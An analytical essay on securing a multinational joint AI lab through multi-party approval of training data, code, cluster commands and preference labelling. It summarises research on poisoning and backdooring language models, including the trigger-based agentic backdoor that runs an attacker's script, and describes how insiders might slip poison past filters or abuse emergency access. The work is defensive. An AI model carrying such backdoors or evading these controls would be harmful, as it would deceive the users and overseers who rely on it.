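Suppose B's engineer proposes two million pages from web forums in B's language. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top level of RAND's framework, would require the lab to receive all outside data in a staging area physically separate from its internal systems. Nothing in staging can reach the model, so the engineer can bring the pages in without a second signature. The engineer only has to record where each page came from and when, and which model wrote any machine-generated text.

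Automated filters then screen the batch. Under the draft standard, whatever they flag goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. Clearing a flagged page should require signatures from rival states, because B's reviewer could otherwise approve the pages B most wants in the training data. B's reviewer might explain that the filter flagged a page because of local slang. A's reviewer checks that this explanation fits the page, and that the page contains no strange strings or instructions addressed to a model.

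The pages that pass screening go into write-once storage, where nobody can edit or erase them. Before a batch goes in, each signatory uses their own state's equipment to compute its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and confirms that the batch is the one that came out of screening. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of storage, with copies in several places, regular re-hashing and a log of every transformation. If engineers later remove duplicates, A's signatory can run the approved script on the stored batch and check whether the result has the same hash as the engineers' version.

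A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the batch since the pair approved it. If the batch was poisoned when they approved it, the poison is still there, though investigators will be able to find it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, similarly argues for tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way, partly because auditors of the finished model could use the record.

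The last step is to include the batch in the training mix. Changing any source's share of the mix should also require two signatures, because B could otherwise triple the share of a forum it controls without adding any pages. B's signatory gives the reason for the change, and A's signatory examines the small test runs meant to support it and checks which sources gain share.

### How little poison is enough

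Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to attack a larger model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their standard setup used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions.

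Each poisoned document began with a stretch of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest model.

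Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish would be of little use to B. Anthropic, which took part in the research, claims the finding only for simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive later stages of training.

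In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and whether it would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used the clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The most effective poison was plain prose. One document was a note about a routine software fix, which mentioned that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. That command downloads and runs whatever script the attacker has put online.

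When poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 93 percent of the prompts that contained such a path. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the rate was 1.4 percent. A useful backdoor may therefore take far more than 250 documents, though they would still be a very small part of the corpus.

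It is unclear how these results carry over to frontier models. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attack grew stronger with model size, from 13 percent in the smallest model to 52 and then 93 percent. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a milder effect, a preference for one name over another, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that the larger ones kept less of it after fine-tuning. None of these experiments trained a model of more than 13 billion parameters from scratch.

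### What a filter lets through

Banerjee and Aarne used the figure of 250 documents to work out how accurate a filter would have to be:

1. They put the average poisoned document at 1,150 tokens, so about 287,000 poisoned tokens have to reach the model.
2. A filter that catches 99.9 percent of poison lets through one token in 1,000. The attacker therefore has to supply about 287 million tokens, or 250,000 documents.
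3. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, trains on 100 trillion tokens.
4. The attacker's 287 million tokens are about 0.0003 percent of that corpus.

If the filter caught 99 percent, 29 million tokens would be enough.

The calculation extrapolates from models of up to 13 billion parameters to one almost 400 times larger, and it uses a gibberish backdoor as a proxy for something more harmful. Its document length is also too low. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which would raise the attacker's total to 420 million. It also assumes that the filter never discards good text, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. The calculation is a rough guide at best, but the share would still be tiny if the true figure were a hundred times higher.

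The calculation assumes an outsider who cannot see the filter and has to put a very large number of documents on the web. A joint lab has a further problem. If B's engineer can run the filter in private, B can write 250,000 documents at home, test them all, and submit only the 250 that pass.

Human readers cannot make up for the filter's mistakes. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 2.5 million working years to read 100 trillion tokens. If two signatories read 10,000 documents chosen at random, their chance of finding any of the 250 would be about 1 in 35,000, assuming the rest of the corpus has documents of similar length. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the corpus, the quarantined documents alone would take one person 2,500 working years to read.

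Co-signing can therefore control what people do to the data, including which batches go in, which version of the filter runs, and how much weight each source gets. A's signature on the forum batch can certify that the pages came from the stated source and went through the approved filter, but not that they are clean. The rule would stop B's engineer from adding a folder overnight, but it would offer much less protection if B's intelligence service had been posting on those forums for years.

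### Poison that looks harmless

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and two people could read some of them in full. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this would help.

Researchers told one model, the teacher, to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a set of general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. For example, the teacher answered "59°" when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other models trained on these answers still showed a fondness for the United Kingdom, even when they came from a different company than the teacher.

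The researchers then told an AI judge the target, the method and the name of the teacher, and asked it to remove the poison. It flagged between 1.4 and 5.8 percent of the poisoned samples, depending on the target. GPT-4.1, trained on what was left of the British dataset, named the United Kingdom in 56 percent of its answers to questions about its favourite things, about the same as without the judge's filtering. When another model reworded every answer in the dataset, the figure fell only to 44 percent. The judge was capable of finding poison, since it caught all of it in two other datasets built to look innocent.

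A fondness for Britain is very different from sabotage, and most of these datasets were poisoned throughout, which B could do only if it supplied the whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues thought the samples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test human reviewers. At ten seconds a sample, one person could read all 52,000 in about four working weeks, but would probably find nothing to object to in a sample like "59°".

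The lab has two better options than reading the data. One is to limit how much of a dataset any one state supplies. In Phantom Transfer, the poisoned share mattered more than the number of poisoned samples: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. But a limit would do little against an ordinary backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the backdoor takes hold, and *SilentCall* (2026), which reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, found the same.

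The other option is to control how the data is made. The poison in Phantom Transfer came from a short instruction to the teacher model, which any signatory could have read in a few seconds. If A's and B's engineers had to start each generation job together, and both saw the instructions and the teacher model's hash, B could not secretly add a line about loving B. This fails if the teacher is already compromised, so the lab would need to apply the same care to every model whose output it trains on.

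Statistics on the whole dataset may also reveal a hidden bias that a judge of single samples misses. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that simple text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, could reveal the topic of the hidden bias. Each state could run such a test on its own copy of the data. If the test revealed a bias, the lab would know to reject the dataset, which is easier than finding the bad samples in it.

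### Who may change a filter, and who may see it

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve every change to a filter. An attacker might otherwise replace the filter with a worse one, or spoil it gradually by tampering with its development. Two signatories can run the old and new versions on the same million documents and look only at the documents whose classification changed. If the new version admits 3,000 documents that the old one rejected, they can read a good part of them. They may learn much less from reading the filter's code, since many filters are small trained models. Whoever trains one could poison its training data, so that data needs paired approval as well.

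Banerjee and Aarne also want to keep the filters secret, because an attacker who knows how they work can write documents that get past them. They suggest assigning each stage to a different team, with one catching spam, for example, and another looking for hidden messages, so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They concede that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power among the few people who know all of it.

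A company can have both secrecy and joint approval if it trusts the few people who do the approving. In a joint lab run by rival states, the two conflict, because state B's signatory can't judge a change to a filter without learning how the filter works. Dividing the stages between states would be worse. If B's team ran the only filter for hidden messages, B would know exactly how to hide one. Mixed teams avoid that, but B would then have someone on every team and could assemble the whole pipeline from their reports.

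The lab could get round this with two layers of filters. A shared filter for spam and duplicates would be open to all five states, and every change to it would need two signatures. Each state would also run a private filter for poisoned data on its own machines, and could drop up to, say, 2 percent of any batch without giving reasons. B's documents would then have to pass four filters that B had never seen. The limit would stop A from using its filter to remove everything favourable to B, but the five private filters could together still remove nearly 10 percent of the good text. B could also learn something about the other states' filters from which of its pages disappeared, so those states would have to keep changing them.

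### Who may know the planted samples

Finally, Banerjee and Aarne propose planting samples that a working filter should catch, and investigating whenever any get through. Secrecy matters even more here, because if B's engineer has the list of planted samples, they can weaken the filter as much as they like and add a rule that catches everything on the list.

Every team at the lab contains rivals, so no team can safely write the list of planted samples. E's staff could write it alone, but B would then need to bribe or threaten only one person in E's office. Each state could more safely plant its own samples and keep them secret from the other four. Before screening, each state would enter the hash of its list in a register that all five can read. After screening, it would reveal the list, and the others would check it against the hash. During screening, B would know at most a fifth of the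 samples.

The hash also prevents a state caught adding real poison from excusing it as a test of the filter, because any suspicious document missing from the lists needs another explanation. Before training began, the lab would still have to remove the planted samples that the filter missed. Since this changes the dataset, it too should need two signatures.

If each state planted 200 samples, a filter that caught 99.9 percent of them would miss about one, and a filter that caught 99 percent would miss about ten. The lab could tell when somebody had made a filter worse overall. It would probably not notice if B's engineer had made an exception for pages containing one unusual phrase, because the other states would have no reason to plant that phrase. Comparing the filter's output before and after each change might expose the exception, but only if the test documents included the phrase.

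## Multi-party authorization for training code and clusters

Signatures on the training data do not stop B's engineer from changing the data loader to read a second folder, or an administrator from logging in to the cluster and replacing a checkpoint.

In an account last updated in June 2024, Google describes the same two ways into its own services: the software supply chain, which is the path code takes from an engineer's keyboard to a running machine, and administrative access. Google requires a second person for both. If only one needed approval, an insider could use the other, either by editing the running job or by putting the change in the code and waiting for the next restart.

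### One change to the training code

Suppose B's engineer writes 40 new lines of code to make the data loader skip damaged files instead of crashing. The engineer submits them to the lab's repository, which stores every version of the code and blocks the new lines from the official version until somebody else approves them.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry standard against software tampering, covers this step. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added levels for source code. At the highest, Source Level 4, SLSA's *Source* (2025) requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of versions from which an organisation builds its real software. Their approval applies only to the final text, so B's engineer can't get 40 lines approved and then add two more. It also applies to only one destination, so code approved for an experiment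 needs a new review before it enters the main training program.

However, each organisation decides whom to trust, so two engineers from B would satisfy Level 4. SLSA (2025) noted while drafting the levels that organisations may set a higher bar. The joint lab would have to set one by requiring approval from two of its three sides (A and C; B and D; and E), as it does for data. SLSA lets an organisation attach its own labels to the signed record of each version. The lab could use a label to show which sides had approved, and all five states could then check that label.

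SLSA counts only humans as trusted people. If an AI model wrote the 40 lines, two people would have to review them, and in the joint lab those two should come from different sides. SLSA allows exceptions for "trusted robots", such as a program that copies code between repositories, as long as no single person can influence the robot's code. A coding model that A supplied and could alter at home should not qualify.

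A reviewer from A now reads the change, and the repository runs automated tests. One test could train a tiny model on a fixed sample and compare the files the program opened with the approved list, which would expose a second folder. B's engineer might try to weaken that test in the same change, so the tests need the same review as the code. The tests would still miss a folder that the program opens only after a million steps. The reviewer has to catch that by reading the code, and may not understand it well enough to do so.

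After approval, the lab has to turn the code into a program that the cluster can run. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes doing this on an isolated build system rather than on engineers' own machines. The build system signs a certificate that lists the source code, the build settings and the hash of the finished program, so anyone can trace the program back to the reviewed code.

This makes the build system a good target. SLSA gives the example of SolarWinds, where attackers broke into the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour to each build. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed it. The joint lab could have A, B and E each build the program separately and compare hashes. This works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file, which takes some engineering, but then no side has to trust another's build machine.

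Finally, the cluster must not run anything else. Google's clusters use a system called Borg, whose central controller checks each job against a written policy before issuing the credentials the job needs to reach data, even if the person who submitted the job is authorized to run it. By default, the policy covers settings as well as code. This would matter a great deal in training, because the dataset's location and the share of each source are usually settings. Without this check, B's engineer could point an approved program at the wrong folder. Google also rechecks running jobs at least once a day and alerts their owners if one no longer complies. In the joint lab, that alert should go to all three sides.

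Google keeps the source code behind each program for at least 18 months. The joint lab should probably keep its own source code for as long as anyone uses the model, since a backdoor might not be discovered for years.

### One command on a running job

Suppose next that the training run becomes unstable. An administrator from A wants to go back to the previous day's checkpoint and skip the batches that seem to have caused the instability. This is routine work, but the same access would let the administrator load a checkpoint that A had doctored.

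Multi-party authorization is software that blocks a sensitive command until another authorised person has approved it. In the joint lab it could work like this:

1. **Request.** The administrator does not log in to the machines. They choose "restart from checkpoint" in a tool that offers a fixed list of commands, and enter the checkpoint's hash and the batches to skip.
2. **Reason.** They link the request to the incident report on the unstable run. The software checks that the report exists and concerns this job.
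3. **Approval.** An administrator from another side sees the exact command, checks that the hash is in the lab's register of checkpoints, and approves or refuses.
4. **Time limit.** The permission expires after an hour, whether or not anyone has used it.
5. **Log.** The software sends a record of the request, the approval and the result to all five states.

Google already uses tools it calls safe proxies, which let harmless commands, such as listing how busy the machines are, run without approval. When an engineer needs broader access, Google grants it temporarily, typically for less than a day. Google says its longer-term aim is for automation or pre-checked software to make every change to its live systems, with an audited emergency route for exceptions.

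Restricting people to a fixed list of commands matters as much as requiring a second person's approval. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book on secure systems, points out that an approver knows precisely what a narrow command will do, but not what someone will do after logging in. A knowledgeable insider with an open session can easily get round many of the tools that record what people type, and even a full transcript can be hard to follow.

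Barrett and colleagues also warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone standing over their desk. They advise organisations to make sure people can say no before building such a system. An administrator from B is unlikely to defer to one from A, so the joint lab may have less of this problem between sides. The problem could be worse within a side, if D's junior engineer has to answer a request from B's most senior one. Requiring approval from another side also addresses that case.

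Another weakness of multi-party authorization is that all the approvers usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer. An attacker who can break into one can probably break into several, and then approve their own requests. Google's remedy is to require confirmation on a separate, hardened phone. In the joint lab, each state could supply its own approval devices, so that whoever runs the lab's office computers could not forge another state's consent.

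### The NSA's rule for administrators

The NSA tried to introduce two-person control for its administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million documents. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had the same kind of access (The Washington Times, 2013). According to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, the agency was considering requiring two people of comparable authority and experience to be present whenever anyone opened highly sensitive data, even for maintenance.

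Alexander soon announced a "two-man rule", which a news report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) describes as a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information. A later report, quoted in Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, adds that the agency had locked its server rooms and that only a team of two could open them. Alexander said that some 15,000 sites needed fixing, which would take time.

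The two-person rule for data centres was one of 40 security measures that the NSA's director wanted in place by June 2015. That month, the agency told Congress it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the riskiest. The NSA had fully carried out two of them and partly carried out two more, including the two-person rule. It had no guidance on managing the keys, and auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, another of the seven measures.

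In 2019, the NSA's inspector general was still reporting data centres without proper two-person controls, according to Defense One (2019). *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) reports the same complaint in a later inspector general's report, more than eight years after Alexander's announcement.

The NSA had a single chain of command, a large budget and an embarrassing reason to act quickly. The joint lab might have the budget but would lack the other two. However, it would have a handful of server rooms instead of thousands of sites, and B's staff would be eager to report any rack that A left unlocked. The lab should have them check, because someone who can open a rack and plug in a keyboard may be able to bypass the approval software.

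### The SL5 draft standard

The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines these controls for AI. It divides a lab's network into two parts. Weight enclaves are isolated networks that hold the protected models and the machines that train, run or study them. Everything else happens on a wider internal network with no outside connection.

Inside an enclave, which holds the weights, machines run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Nobody may write code interactively there, even to experiment. Each lab decides which commands need approval from two people, focusing on those that involve protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, a person cleared to the highest of five levels.

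The draft also applies two-person integrity, which the Navy used for its cipher keys, to the hardened rooms that house the whole internal network. Only custodians may enter these rooms unescorted. A custodian must continuously escort vendors and anyone with a lower clearance, and the lab logs what these visitors do.

Outside the enclaves, researchers may run code that has not been through full human review, including experiments that AI models write and carry out, as long as it runs in confined machines with few privileges. Google, which has the same difficulty, says that the iterative development of machine-learning code does not suit human review before each run, and that it uses "alternative controls", which it does not specify. The draft's division is a reasonable answer for a joint lab, which could let B's engineers experiment on small models without a signature. But anything that began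 as an experiment, such as a filter or reward model, should go through the full approval process before the main run uses it.

The draft includes one control that does not depend on anybody's approval, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If the weights take up 10 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying them out over the network would take about 116 days, even with two corrupt signatories. The limit does not prevent tampering, because tampering only requires sending a small change into the enclave.

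Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for labs in one country. The group behind it states its mission on the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* as helping "U.S. AI Labs" reach that level. Under the draft, staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances. The lab assigns clearance levels, and its security chief accredits the protected rooms. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting may be too weak against the most capable states and that labs may need a government's help.

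A joint lab could not adopt this unchanged, because whoever grants custodian clearance decides who can work with the weights. If A's officials ran the vetting, they could keep B's engineers out or escort them everywhere. The approval rule also has a gap, since a custodian and a junior colleague who are both from A would satisfy it. The lab could close this gap by giving each side its own custodians and requiring approval from custodians on two different sides. Other provisions would need rewriting altogether. For example, the draft asks staff at or above the middle clearance level to report foreign contacts, which in a joint lab would include most of the people they see each day.

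### When there is no time to ask

Break-glass access lets someone skip normal approval in an emergency, and the organisation logs the access and reviews it afterwards. Some form of it is unavoidable. In its guidance on two-person approval, which the SL5 draft reproduces, the American government tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two-person approval where safety depends on an immediate response.

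Google handles emergencies differently for code deployment and administrative access. An engineer can deploy unreviewed code in an emergency by setting a flag and giving a reason. The system then alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service, and saves a snapshot of the code. For administrative access to its most critical services, Google requires a second person even in an emergency. The only exception is when the approval system has failed and nobody can get in to repair it.

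The joint lab could keep its own exceptions small by separating actions that stop or preserve something from actions that change it. Earlier quorums for halting and resuming a run followed the same logic.

| Emergency | What anyone on shift may do alone | What still needs another side |
|---|---|---|
| A failing run | Pause the job and save its current state | Restarting with different code, data or settings |
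| Fire | Cut the power, open the doors and leave | Going back in to repair or replace machines |
| Active theft | Cut all outgoing connections | Reconnecting, or suspending a particular person's access |

Without the last entry, A could shut out B's staff by claiming to have caught one of them stealing. Cutting every connection protects the weights without favouring any party.

Sometimes stopping is not enough, and an engineer needs to act before anyone from another state can approve. The lab should give this emergency access to a few named engineers from each state. Barrett and colleagues recommend that such access work only from specific rooms with extra physical security, that someone monitor every use, and that the teams who rely on it test it regularly. The lab should also automatically alert all five states when someone uses the access, and set an expiry time that the user cannot extend.

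### A fault at night

At 2:40 one morning a network switch fails and the training run stops. The only engineers in the building are from A.

The lab's signed recovery program runs first. It moves the job to spare machines and restarts it from the latest checkpoint. Nobody has to approve this because reviewers from two sides approved the program months ago. On this night the restart fails because the switch died while the cluster was saving that checkpoint, leaving the file incomplete.

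A's engineer therefore requests a restart from the checkpoint before it. Each side keeps an engineer on call, so the request goes to those from B and E, wherever they are, on their own states' devices. If either approves, the restart becomes an ordinary two-person command and the emergency ends.

If neither answers within 20 minutes, A's engineer uses break-glass emergency access, and all five states receive an alert with the reason. For the next two hours, the engineer may restart the approved program with its approved settings from any checkpoint in the shared register, and choose which machines to leave out. They may not load an unregistered file or edit anything. They leave the broken switch in place, since replacing it would require two people from A to work among the machines by themselves. The run continues on slightly fewer chips until morning.

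When the others arrive, engineers from B and E confirm that the job loaded a registered checkpoint and ran signed code. Until they do, the lab should treat the night's training as provisional. Under a similar SLSA rule for source code, an organisation that lets a control lapse can claim its protection again only from a new starting version. If the engineers are not satisfied, the lab can return to the checkpoint from before the fault, losing a few hours' work.

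The lab should almost never allow one person, or one state, to open an unrestricted session on the machines with full privileges alone, even to fix a serious fault. The log of such a session is weak evidence of what was done, so the other states would have to discard whatever the cluster trained afterwards. This would lose about as much time as leaving the cluster idle until somebody from another state arrived.

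### Emergencies that someone arranges

A's engineers may have broken the switch themselves. Large clusters fail often enough that they might only have to wait for a failure on a quiet night. B could also tell its on-call engineer not to answer, so that A has to either use break-glass access and look suspicious or leave the run stopped.

Reviews afterwards can catch some of this. Barrett et al. find that close colleagues make the best reviewers of emergency access, because they know the work and notice when someone repeatedly opens a system without needing to. In the joint lab, A's engineers would have that knowledge but also a reason to keep quiet, so the reviewers should be people from other sides who do the same job. They should count emergencies by state and by shift, as well as unanswered calls.

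Frequent emergencies are dangerous even when all of them are genuine. Barrett and colleagues warn that people can come to treat break-glass access as an everyday tool and its reviews as a formality, which is roughly what happened to the checks at Minot. They suggest treating each use as a sign that the normal tools lack something. If incomplete checkpoints keep waking people up, the lab should change the recovery program to fall back to the previous checkpoint, so that this problem no longer requires break-glass access.

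No review can reliably distinguish a sabotaged switch from a worn-out one, so the lab's main protection is that an insider gains very little from an emergency. In the example, A's engineer gained only the ability to choose among checkpoints that every state had already registered.

### Who runs the approval system

All of this depends on software that somebody has to administer. That person could add a false account for an engineer from E, change "two sides" to "one side", or delete an entry from the log. SLSA defines an administrator by powers like these, including the power to rewrite a repository's history and change its security rules.

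SLSA and Google both apply approval rules to changes in the approval system itself. SLSA recommends that removing anything from a repository's history should require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. At Google, changing the policy that decides which code may run is itself a code change that somebody must review. The joint lab could go further and require all three sides to approve any change to the approval rules or the list of signatories. Each side would then have a veto, but it would do less damage than a veto over daily work because training could continue under the old rules. Removing people needs to be quicker. Each state should be able to withdraw its own staff at once, while removing another state's engineer should require approval from two sides.

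Nobody would need permanent administrator rights under this arrangement. An engineer maintaining the approval system would request temporary access, as for any other sensitive command. Every state would also receive its own copy of the log in real time, so if an administrator deleted an entry from one copy, it would remain in the other four.

The joint lab would still need a way in if the approval system failed and locked everyone out. For such emergencies, Google keeps special keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything done with them. A single person can use those keys, which the joint lab could not accept. The lab could instead split its own key among several states, which would have to combine their parts to use it.

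SLSA's guidance states that every organisation has to trust some platforms, and advises keeping them few and checking them closely. It also states that SLSA does not address a producer that deliberately makes malicious software. If A hosts the cluster, A's technicians could replace the machines that check signatures with ones that accept anything. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can prove to a distant party which software they are running, so that B could check remotely. But they note that current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the check on the code depends partly on a separate processor in the host machine, and commercial makers do not claim to resist an attacker with physical access to the hardware, which A's technicians would have.

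## Separating preference labelling from reward-model training

After the data is cleaned and the code reviewed, the lab still has to teach the model how to answer questions on which its users disagree. It does this using judgments of sample answers, and the five states have honest reasons to want different answers. The lab can divide the work so that nobody both makes the judgments and turns them into scores.

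### From a labeller's choice to the model's behaviour

Suppose a user asks who owns an island that both A and B claim. The partly trained model writes two answers, one that sets out both claims and one that treats B's claim as settled. A labeller, following a written guide on accuracy and even-handedness, picks the first. The lab records the question, both answers and the choice, and repeats this tens of thousands of times.

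The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Its trainers fit it to these records with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82 percent that the labeller picks the first answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices more probable, and it changes the model little when a choice was already probable. If the labeller had picked the second answer, which had an 18 percent chance, training would have pushed the scores about four and a half times as hard.

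In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point. Labellers don't see most of these answers, so a mistake in the reward model affects every question that resembles the one where it arose. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimization.

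### Where people still judge

Much of this labelling no longer involves people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its Claude models, an AI model ranks the answers using principles that people wrote. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns Claude's constitution into separately scored criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, each with a weight that developers can change. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward without a judge.

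People still write the principles, set the weights, choose the judging model, and supply the problems and tests. That gives a few people more influence than thousands of labellers had. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse, so any flaw in the principles affects the model consistently. A joint lab might still prefer written criteria, because five governments can read and sign a page of weights, but nobody can read 40,000 labels and tell what preferences they express overall.

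### How many bad labels it takes

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a labeller who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference data, or 212 pairs, reduced their smaller reward model's accuracy at picking out the safer answer from 73 to about 43 percent when the secret word was present. But the backdoor carried over to the final model only when they poisoned about 5 percent of the data. For an attack on a single topic, or with two rounds of reinforcement learning over the data, 3 percent was enough.

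*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack meant to make a model praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca Cola or refugees, whenever it answered, without needing a trigger. The poisoned preference pairs made up 1 percent of one dataset and 4.6 percent of another, and the effect reached the final model in 18 of 24 attempts. In ten of the twelve attempts to produce praise, nearly all the final model's top-scoring answers praised the target.

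Baumgärtner and colleagues also put poisoned answers into the sample conversations used for fine-tuning. When a clean reward model rescored the poisoned model's answers, it seldom picked a poisoned one until most of the answers were poisoned. They therefore recommend taking the sample conversations and the preference labels from different sources, which could be different states in the joint lab.

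Later work suggests that the result varies widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3 percent of a preference dataset so that 22 models would mention certain names when a trigger was present. These mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 in another, and larger models were not reliably safer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used 10 percent of the pairs to teach two models to criticise AI. Both learned the planted preference on nearly all the training pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30 percent of the time in one and 7 percent in the other.

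For pre-training data, a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size tested, but preference data may be different. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many poisoned pairs an attacker must add, and the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. The minimum number of reversals rises with the distance between what a model would learn from the honest labels and what the attacker wants it to learn. If these results for simplified models carry over, B could introduce a slight slant by tampering with a little data but would have to tamper with much more to cause a drastic change.

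Automatically checked rewards do not fully protect against poisoned training data. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned problems to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 without changing the checking program. When the trigger was present, the five models they tested complied with harmful requests 60 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 26 percent for the same models trained on clean problems. The program checked only the solution to each problem, not the rest of the model's output.

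An attacker can also tamper with a model through users' votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with an ordinary account can plant false facts or insecure coding habits just by choosing prompts and voting on the answers, and that a few hundred such interactions can be enough. If the joint lab trained on votes from all five governments' ministries, every civil servant in B would become a labeller.

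### Four groups, and what each could do alone

The lab could divide the work among four groups. The first writes the guide and any scoring criteria. The second, made up of labellers from several states, judges overlapping samples so that each pair gets one label from each of the three sides. The third trains the reward model, and the fourth checks it against labels the third has never seen.

The people who write the labelling guide could do a lot of damage with small edits. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers reworded the instructions given to AI judges. The new wording still passed the usual benchmarks, but the judges' accuracy fell by up to 27.9 percent on questions of harm. All three sides should therefore sign every change to the guide, after labellers have judged the same thousand pairs under the old and new wording.

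A single labeller has the least power, especially if the majority of the three labels counts. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the same person wrote the prompts and ranked the answers, as labellers had done for the dataset the attack used. Rando and Tramèr suggest that a developer could give these tasks to different people. If one side wrote the prompts and others labelled the answers, B's labeller could not add a trigger and then reward it.

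B's labeller would still decide the result whenever the other two disagreed, which could be often. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that labellers and researchers agreed on only 63 percent of pairs in a widely used Anthropic dataset. At that rate, B's labeller would have the deciding vote on 37 percent of pairs. Many of these would be close calls, where wrong labels do the most harm. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs, a small reward model changed its ranking on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with only 23 percent when the clearest 30 percent were reversed.

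Whoever runs the labelling software could also change labels later, and the labellers might not notice. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared answers, and the software sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91 percent of these swaps. The lab should copy each choice to all five states as soon as the labeller makes it.

**The trainer** can undo everyone else's careful work. They could leave out E's labels, count B's twice, add a few hundred pairs of their own, or train the finished reward model a little further. They may also be able to change the model's values without touching the labels, by choosing a different base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data but built on different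 base models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom". Choosing a base model is therefore partly a choice of values, so it needs signatures too.

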